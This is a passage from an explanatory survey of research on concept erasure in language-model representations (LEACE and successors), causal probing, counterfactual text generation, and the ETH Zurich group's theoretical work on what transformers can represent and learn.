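R-LACE needs repeated optimisation and comes without a guarantee. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues including Cotterell and Ravfogel, replaced it with a formula. The result relies on three conditions being equivalent: no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant guess (linear guardedness), every class has the same mean representation, and the representation has zero covariance with the concept.

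If every class has the same mean representation μ, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess under a convex loss. A linear predictor computes b + Ax from a representation x, so its average output for every class is b + Aμ. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss on each class is at least the loss at that average output, so a predictor that always outputs b + Aμ does at least as well. The converse holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If a constant guess is optimal among linear predictors, no small change to the weights A can reduce the loss, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to A are zero. This forces the class means to be equal.

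The link to covariance takes one line. Let Z_j be 1 if an example belongs to class j and 0 otherwise. For each coordinate X_i,

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z_j = 1) · (E[X_i | Z_j = 1] − E[X_i])

Since every class has a positive probability, the covariance is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

An edit of the form Px + b multiplies the covariance by P, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when P turns the covariance into zero. Many edits do. LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change to the representations. For a concept with two classes it comes to

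r(x) = x − c · [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c]

where c is the covariance between representation and concept, Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations and μ is their mean. All three are simple averages over the data, so the method needs no training. In the experiments it was about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

In a two-dimensional example, two equally common classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The overall mean is (0, 0) and c points along the first coordinate, so the formula gives r(x) = (0, x₂), which sets the first coordinate to its mean and leaves the second unchanged. If the coordinates were correlated, LEACE would replace the first with its best linear prediction from the second. This changes the data less than deleting the coordinate would, and it doesn't reintroduce linear information about the class because the second coordinate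 has no covariance with the class.

Suppose that the second coordinate, x₂, is 1 or −1 in one class and 3 or −3 in the other, with both signs equally likely. Its average is zero in both classes, so the erased data are linearly guarded. But checking whether x₂ is more than 2 away from zero still identifies the class every time.

Several methods try to close this gap. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), by Ravfogel, Francisco Vargas, Goldberg and Cotterell, extends the projection game to nonlinear classifiers built from kernels, which are functions that measure similarity. According to Belrose and colleagues, protection against one kernel did not carry over well to others. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) matches the distributions of the classes and brought nonlinear probes close to chance, but stronger protection required discarding more dimensions. *MANCE* (2026) keeps each edit close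 to naturally occurring representations. It is slower than LEACE and was tested with one kind of nonlinear probe, so a different probe might still recover the concept. The method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) guarantees complete removal only if the representations take finitely many values with a known distribution. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

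### Side effects on other information

On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But the gap rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations, so much of the improvement had come from keeping the old classifier.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) identifies another weakness. A concept can be guarded over a whole dataset without being guarded within each class of the main task. Suppose that female nurses and male surgeons lie at 1 on some coordinate, while male nurses and female surgeons lie at −1. If the four groups are the same size, men and women have the same overall mean, so LEACE changes nothing. But a linear classifier can still perfectly separate male nurses from female nurses. As a remedy, the paper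 examines requiring men and women to have equal means within each profession.

Erasure can also remove too much. LEACE minimises the total change to a representation, but this may not preserve the part that a user needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also requires the edit to leave the covariance with the main task's label unchanged. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that meeting this requirement stretches the representation if the removed concept and the task overlap. If two features point in directions with a cosine of 0.9, projecting one out leaves only 19% of the other's squared length. A different linear map can preserve the second feature in full, but it must stretch some other direction by a factor of about 2.3.

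*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies LEACE, a linear erasure method, to vectors that summarise whole documents. These vectors tend to cluster by language or source instead of by subject. Erasing the language or source merged the clusters and improved searches for similar documents. The gains were larger when the erased concept lay along the directions in which the vectors varied most.

### Erasing parts of speech from language models

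Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to find out what a network relies on. They erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the network then predicted missing words. The effect was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. When they repeated an earlier experiment of this kind that had used INLP, the effect was greatest at layer 6. But INLP deleted 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17, so the INLP result probably reflects a good deal of unrelated damage.

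They then erased part of speech from every layer of several larger models. A change in one layer alters the input to the next, so they fitted the edits in order, each on the output of the layers already edited. As a control, they deleted as many random directions as they had for the concept. They also tried SAL, an older linear method that ignores correlations between coordinates. The table gives bits per byte of text for four of the seven models, where lower is better. The last column is for a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

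| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues took this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The contrast with random deletion supports this conclusion, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because both Pythia models in the table did worse after LEACE than a baseline that ignores context. Losing grammatical information alone should not have made them do worse than that baseline, so the edits probably also produced internal states that did not occur in training. The researchers called for tests on much narrower concepts.

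### Separating a concept from what accompanies it

Erasure is also hard to judge when the erased concept is correlated with another. Suppose a language model produces only two verbs, the singular "goes" 70% of the time and the plural "walk" 30% of the time. Knowing which verb is coming reveals its grammatical number, which is 0.88 bits of information. Even if a projection removes exactly the direction for number, the direction for the verb still reveals it. A researcher who insisted on zero remaining information about number would have to delete the verb too.

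Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, dealt with this by splitting each representation into a concept part and a remainder, then combining parts from different contexts at random. This breaks the correlation. They also measured information from the language model's own next-word probabilities, which avoids the choice of probe that had troubled the earlier work. They set four criteria:

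- Erasure: the remainder contains no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: the concept part contains all of it.
- Containment: the concept part contains nothing else about the next word.
- Stability: the remainder keeps everything else.

Guerner and colleagues scored each criterion as a ratio, with 1 as the ideal, and tested the single direction that LEACE finds for each concept. For verb number in English, GPT-2 scored 0.78 for erasure, 0.52 for encapsulation, 0.87 for containment and 1.00 for stability, and Llama 2 scored much the same. Grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2 scored lower, with 0.57 for erasure and 0.34 for encapsulation. LEACE's direction therefore captures only part of the concept. The researchers could not tell whether the rest was nonlinear or whether correlations had skewed LEACE's results. Searching directly for the direction that scores best on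 their criteria was computationally infeasible.

They then tried to control the concept as well as remove it. They kept the rest of a representation, replaced the concept part with parts taken from singular or plural contexts, and checked whether the model now preferred "walks" or "walk". For English verb number, both models chose the form matching the inserted value almost as reliably as they had originally chosen the correct form, but the method failed for French gender.

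A harder test used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the food. It tested whether editing a classifier's representation has the same effect on its predicted star rating as rewriting the review. With BERT and five possible ratings, replacing the concept part reduced LEACE's error in the direction of the effect from 0.77 to 0.58, and INLP's from 0.60 to 0.54. With GPT-2, LEACE's error barely changed, from 1.00 to 0.99.

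### The same sentence from an edited model

Researchers also edit language models to change a fact or a style of answering. To see an edit's side effects, they would like to know what a particular sentence would have been if the edited model had written it. Running the edited model does not show this, because language models choose words partly at random, so two runs can differ even without an edit.

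Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, held the randomness in sampling fixed. A language model gives every candidate for the next token a score. Adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and choosing the token with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities. Suppose "Paris" scores 2.0 and "Rome" 1.0, with noise of 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 1.5, so "Paris" is chosen. If an edit changes the scores to 1.2 and 1.9, the same noise gives totals of 1.5 and 2.4, so "Rome" is chosen instead.

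The noise behind an existing sentence is unknown, but each chosen token must have had the highest total, which limits what the noise could have been. The researchers' algorithm draws noise that satisfies this condition and then runs the edited model with it. The result depends on the assumed sampling method, because other methods give the same probabilities but different counterfactual sentences, and no data can show which is right. Ravfogel and colleagues chose Gumbel noise because it is simple and has a long history in models of human choice.

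They tested several kinds of edit on GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. The MEMIT method changed single facts, so that the model placed the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand. Steering methods shifted the representations to make answers more truthful or to change gender. The last comparison was between LLaMA3 and its instruction-tuned version. For each edit, the original model continued 500 openings from Wikipedia, most of them unrelated to the edit. An ideal edit would have left these continuations unchanged.

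Even MEMIT, the most precise method, produced sentences that differed from the originals by 10–15% in edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions relative to length. In one example, instruction tuning changed an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player. Part of the difference arises because one changed token alters the context for all later ones, so a large distance need not mean that the edit affected many separate choices.

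The edits also did not reliably change the fact they targeted. Of 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. When the city changed, other details often changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became Pope Hadrian.

### A direction that switches between context and memory

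In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single direction that controls whether a model answers from its prompt or from what it learned in training. A prompt might state, for example, that Paris is in England and then ask where Paris is. The researchers added an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. After fine-tuning on this task, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 85–95% of questions correctly under both instructions.

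Minder and colleagues looked for where the choice happens by running a model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction. They copied only the output of the attention components at the last token from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer switched. These components bring in information from earlier in the prompt. A 32-layer model has over 4 billion combinations of layers, too many to try, so they devised a search whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

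They then found one direction, within a single layer of each model, that determines which source the model follows. Changing the value along this direction switches the answer between England and France. The direction found in a fine-tuned model also worked in models of the same family that had not been fine-tuned, with prompts that contained no instruction. Models that did better on the task separated the two kinds of answer more clearly along this direction.

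The direction's transfer to other models is the best evidence that it is real. Sutter and colleagues later showed that a sufficiently complex map can match any network to any algorithm, but this map is a single line, and it worked in models it had not been fitted to. But the experiments cover only an all-or-nothing choice between the supplied text and outside knowledge. Minder and colleagues motivated the study with a reader who asks for criticisms of a newspaper article, and a good answer needs both.

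## The Zurich group and the theory of language models, 2020 to 2026

Cotterell's research group at ETH Zurich, Rycolab, works on computational linguistics, natural language processing and machine learning. The group had stopped accepting doctoral students by April 2024. By spring 2025 the bibliographic database dblp listed 191 conference papers and 22 journal articles under Cotterell's name. In February 2026 Cotterell's personal page described the lab as having "reached critical mass" and still gave the rank of tenure-track assistant professor, to which the ETH Board appointed Cotterell in 2019.

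Cotterell co-supervises several doctoral students. Anej Svete, a fellow at the ETH AI Center and an author of much of the group's theoretical work, has Valentina Boeva as a second adviser. Svete has also worked at the Allen Institute for AI and visited the University of Washington in 2026. Andreas Opedal studies how language models do arithmetic and how people process language as they read. Opedal's other advisers are Mrinmaya Sachan and Bernhard Schölkopf, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Jana Zeller studies visual reasoning under Cotterell and Wieland Brendel.

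Clara Meister, once a contact for students wanting to write a thesis with the group, stayed at ETH after the doctorate to help design a master's programme in AI and data technologies. Ethan Wilcox joined the department as a postdoctoral fellow in September 2022 and wrote several papers with Cotterell on reading times. Wilcox's CV lists an assistant professorship in computational linguistics at Georgetown University from August 2024.

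Sachan, who also works at ETH, often co-authors papers with Cotterell and has co-advised master's students with him. They also teach a course on language models. According to the syllabus for ETH Zürich's *Large Language Models, Spring 2024* (2023), Cotterell teaches the first five weeks, which cover probability theory, the main types of language model and text generation. Sachan then teaches fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval, and a third lecturer covers security, privacy and harms. Svete, the head teaching assistant, says the class has about 600 students and more than 25 assistants.

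The group's other courses in spring 2024 were on formal language theory, the philosophical basis of natural language processing, and the technology's use in society. Students in the last course discussed how far people should trust ChatGPT and whether chatbots should ever have a role in legal decisions. The only conclusion in the course description is that many questions about reliability and social impact remain open. Cotterell has also co-written papers on predicting the outcomes of court cases and one on the ethics of automating legal actors.

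Cotterell still helps organise competitions, including BabyLM, which ran for the third time in 2025. Teams train language models on no more than 100 million words. The aim is to close the gap with children, who learn a language from far fewer words than most models need. The organisers found that the amount of training computation did not fully explain how well the models did.

### Language models as distributions over strings

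In its theoretical work, the group studies which probability distributions over strings an architecture (the general design of a network before training) can represent with some choice of parameters. Probing and concept erasure, by contrast, start from a trained network.

Theorists have traditionally classified machines by the sets of strings they recognise, where a machine either accepts or rejects each string. A language model gives each string a probability instead. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore called it a category error to compare language models with Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. They used probabilistic Turing machines for the comparison and showed that, when allowed to write out intermediate steps before answering, recurrent networks and transformers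 (the architecture behind most current language models) can represent the same distributions over strings as these machines.

A model that predicts one token at a time doesn't automatically define a distribution over finite strings. Suppose the probability of stopping is 1/4 after the first token, 1/9 after the second, 1/16 after the third, and so on. The probability of never stopping is then

(3/4) · (8/9) · (15/16) · … = 1/2

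and the probabilities of all finite strings add up to only one half. If the model always stops with a probability of at least 1%, the problem disappears, because the chance of continuing for t tokens is at most 0.99^t, which shrinks to zero. Models without this defect are called tight, and Cotterell's lectures cover them before any neural network.

The simplest distributions in this theory come from finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another as it reads or writes each symbol, with the current state as its only memory. In a probabilistic automaton, each state has a probability for every possible next move and for stopping, and these probabilities add up to 1.

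An n-gram model predicts the next token from the previous n − 1 tokens, so a bigram model uses one token and a trigram model uses two. Any n-gram model is a finite-state automaton whose state records those tokens. Other finite-state automata can retain information for longer. For example, a small one can ensure that the last letter of a string matches the first, however many letters lie between them. No n-gram model can do this, because in a long enough string the first letter is no longer among the previous n − 1 tokens.

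### An n-gram model inside a transformer

*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) connected this old class of models with the transformer. A transformer represents each token as a vector and uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. It passes the result through a small network and computes a score for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

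A bigram model shows why a match is possible. Suppose the only tokens are "very", "good" and an end marker, and that after "very" their probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. A transformer can reproduce these numbers in three steps:

1. It represents "very" as the vector (1, 0) and "good" as (0, 1).
2. Its output layer multiplies the vector by a matrix with one column for each of the two words. The column for "very" contains the logarithms of the three probabilities, −1.61, −0.36 and −2.30. Multiplying by (1, 0) selects this column.
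3. The softmax exponentiates the three scores, which gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 again. They already add up to 1, so the division changes nothing.

Simulating a bigram model needs no attention, because the vector of the latest token contains everything the model uses. A trigram model also uses the token before it. One attention head can fetch that token by putting all its weight on the previous position. The small network then needs one unit for each pair of tokens. Each unit computes max(0, x + y − 1), where x is 1 if the earlier token is the first of the pair and y is 1 if the latest token is the second, and both are 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 for its own pair and 0 for all others, and the output layer has one column per pair. Longer n-grams need more heads and more units.

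The construction is exact but inefficient, because a trigram model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs of preceding tokens. The construction also relies on hard attention, which selects a single position, whereas the usual soft attention gives some weight to every available position.

A proof of this kind sets a minimum for what the architecture can represent. It does not show that training would find such parameters, or that a trained transformer works this way if it predicts like a trigram model.

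### Why a shorter view can help

Developers often restrict some of a transformer's attention to a fixed window of recent tokens. This local attention takes less computation because the amount grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Several groups had found that it also improved predictions, although the restriction would seem to make the model weaker. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, explained the improvement by working out which sets of strings each kind of attention can recognise.

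They translated attention into temporal logic, a language for statements about what happened earlier in a sequence. The operator P means "at some earlier position" and Y means "at the previous position". They had shown in 2025 that transformers with global attention and fixed numerical precision recognise exactly the sets of strings that formulas using only P can define. Local attention with a window of one adds Y to the operators these formulas can use.

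The operators P and Y can each express something the other cannot. The formula P(a ∧ ¬P⊤), evaluated just after the end of the string, means that some earlier position holds an a and has nothing before it, so the string begins with a. A formula using only Y cannot express this, because it can only refer back a fixed number of steps and the string may be longer. Y(a), evaluated at the same point, means that the string ends with a, which P alone cannot express. In a long string of alternating a's and b's, both letters appear many times before the end, and a formula using only P cannot determine which came last.

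An earlier result from the group supports the same conclusion. When two positions tie for the highest score, a transformer with hard attention needs a rule for choosing between them. In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) showed that always choosing the leftmost makes the model strictly weaker than also allowing the rightmost. The leftmost version is equivalent to soft attention, which suggests that ordinary transformers also have difficulty finding the most recent occurrence of something.

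A transformer that combines global and local attention has both operators, P and Y, and can recognise more than a transformer with either kind of attention alone. For example, it can check whether a string contains "ab" anywhere, with the formula P(b ∧ Y(a)). It still cannot check whether brackets are correctly nested, up to two deep. If a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, the pairs "aa" and "bb" must alternate in a valid string, at any distance from each other, so the model would need to determine which pair occurred most recently.

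The theory also predicts, less obviously, that a window of one token is better than a longer window. With a window of three, the corresponding operator means "somewhere in the last three positions" and does not distinguish between them. With a window of one, the model can look back exactly three positions by applying Y in three successive layers. Li and Cotterell proved that longer windows are strictly less expressive unless the model also has suitable information about position, such as, for a window of two, whether a position is odd or even.

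In their experiments, transformers with both kinds of attention recognised more of the artificial languages and did better on strings longer than those in training. A window of one consistently worked best. The common sinusoidal and rotary position encodings did not make up for a lack of local attention. On WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, the combination with a window of one also predicted text best. This result is encouraging but supports the explanation only indirectly, because the theorems are about recognising strings, not assigning them probabilities.

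### Which languages networks learn easily

Cotterell's 2018 and 2019 studies had compared human languages, which differ in many ways at once. Artificial languages let researchers vary one property at a time and know the correct probabilities exactly.

In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) generated probabilistic finite-state automata of varying complexity and trained recurrent networks and transformers on strings sampled from them. They tested which properties of an automaton predicted how well the networks learned it. The average length of the strings and the automaton's rank were strong predictors for both architectures.

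The rank measures how varied the automaton's predictions are. Each state has a list of scores for the next symbol, the logarithms of its probabilities. If an automaton has 100 states whose lists are all weighted sums of the same five, its rank is 5. The rank matters because a neural language model's output layer computes all its scores from a single vector. If the vector has four numbers, the scores can vary in at most four independent ways, too few to match arbitrary lists of rank 5. The number of states alone does not show whether an automaton exceeds this limit. Other properties also had significant effects, which differed between recurrent networks and transformers.

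Rank and length describe a language as a whole and do not show where in a string the useful information lies. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, which Svete lists as an oral presentation at ACL 2025. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others before it has seen enough data to decide. The paper defines m-local entropy, which measures how uncertain the next symbol remains given only a short stretch of preceding symbols, where m sets the length of the stretch.

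Two invented languages illustrate the measure. In both, a string consists of three random choices between a and b, each written twice. The first language puts the copies side by side, as in "aabbaa", and the second repeats the whole sequence, as in "abaaba". Each language has eight equally likely strings, so each string carries 3 bits. In the first language, a symbol matches the one before it 80% of the time on average, so knowing the previous symbol leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next. In the second, they match only half the time, which leaves 1 bit. The second language therefore has the higher local entropy, although a reader who remembers all the earlier symbols can predict both equally well.

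Someya and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on altered versions of natural-language texts and on languages generated by probabilistic automata. Both had more difficulty with languages with higher local entropy. This is more surprising for transformers, whose attention can reach any earlier position directly. The researchers concluded that neural language models, like people, are highly sensitive to local statistics. The effect appeared in both the altered natural text and the artificial languages, so it is less likely to come from a peculiarity of either.

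### Functions that random initialisation misses

Training starts from random parameters, and such preferences may arise because some functions are much easier to reach from there than others. The standard hard case is PARITY, which outputs 1 if a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Transformers can represent PARITY but consistently fail to learn it.

Earlier researchers had traced the failure to sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually. For PARITY, flipping any bit changes the output, so its sensitivity on every string of length N is N. Transformers seemed biased toward functions with low average sensitivity.

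Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, looked at the whole distribution of sensitivities instead of the average. Their definitions give these values for the 32 strings of five bits:

| Function | Outputs 1 if | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | the number of ones is even | 5 | 0 |
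| FIRST | the first bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MAJORITY | there are more ones than zeros | 1.875 | 12 |

FIRST has the lowest average sensitivity, but flipping the first bit always changes its output. MAJORITY has many strings, such as 11110, on which no single flip changes the output. As the string length N increases, the average sensitivity of MAJORITY grows roughly as √N, while that of FIRST stays at 1. Average sensitivity therefore suggests that FIRST should be easier than MAJORITY.

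But Kövér and colleagues proved that, for long inputs, FIRST has the same problem as PARITY. For a transformer with L layers and vectors of D numbers, they considered functions with fewer than

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0. With 12 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, the exponent is about 16.3. The parameter settings that produce such functions have zero volume in the space of all settings, as a line has zero area in a plane, so random initialisation will almost surely miss them. PARITY and FIRST have no such strings and fall under the theorem. MAJORITY has nearly 2^N, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of N.

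This is compatible with Li and Cotterell's finding that global attention can recognise strings beginning with *a*. They showed that suitable parameters exist, while Kövér and colleagues measured how much of the parameter space those parameters occupy.

Zero volume alone does not prevent training from finding a function, although Kövér and colleagues call the excluded functions "provably unlearnable". For example, the line that best fits a set of points has a single combination of slope and intercept, which also has zero volume, and gradient descent finds it easily. The argument therefore needs evidence about what happens after initialisation. In the experiments, randomly initialised transformers had sensitivities heavily skewed towards zero, and the skew persisted after training. Transformers also learned MAJORITY reliably. The researchers conjecture that MAJORITY has positive volume, but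 have not proved it.

The theorem also requires one set of parameters to work at every length, with a fixed minimum confidence in each answer. It assumes that layer normalisation divides each vector by its exact spread, but implementations usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues proved that, with this constant, the only functions transformers can recognise at every length are those that always give the same answer. This excludes even MAJORITY, which transformers learned in the experiments, so a function that is impossible at unlimited length may still be learnable at the lengths used in practice.
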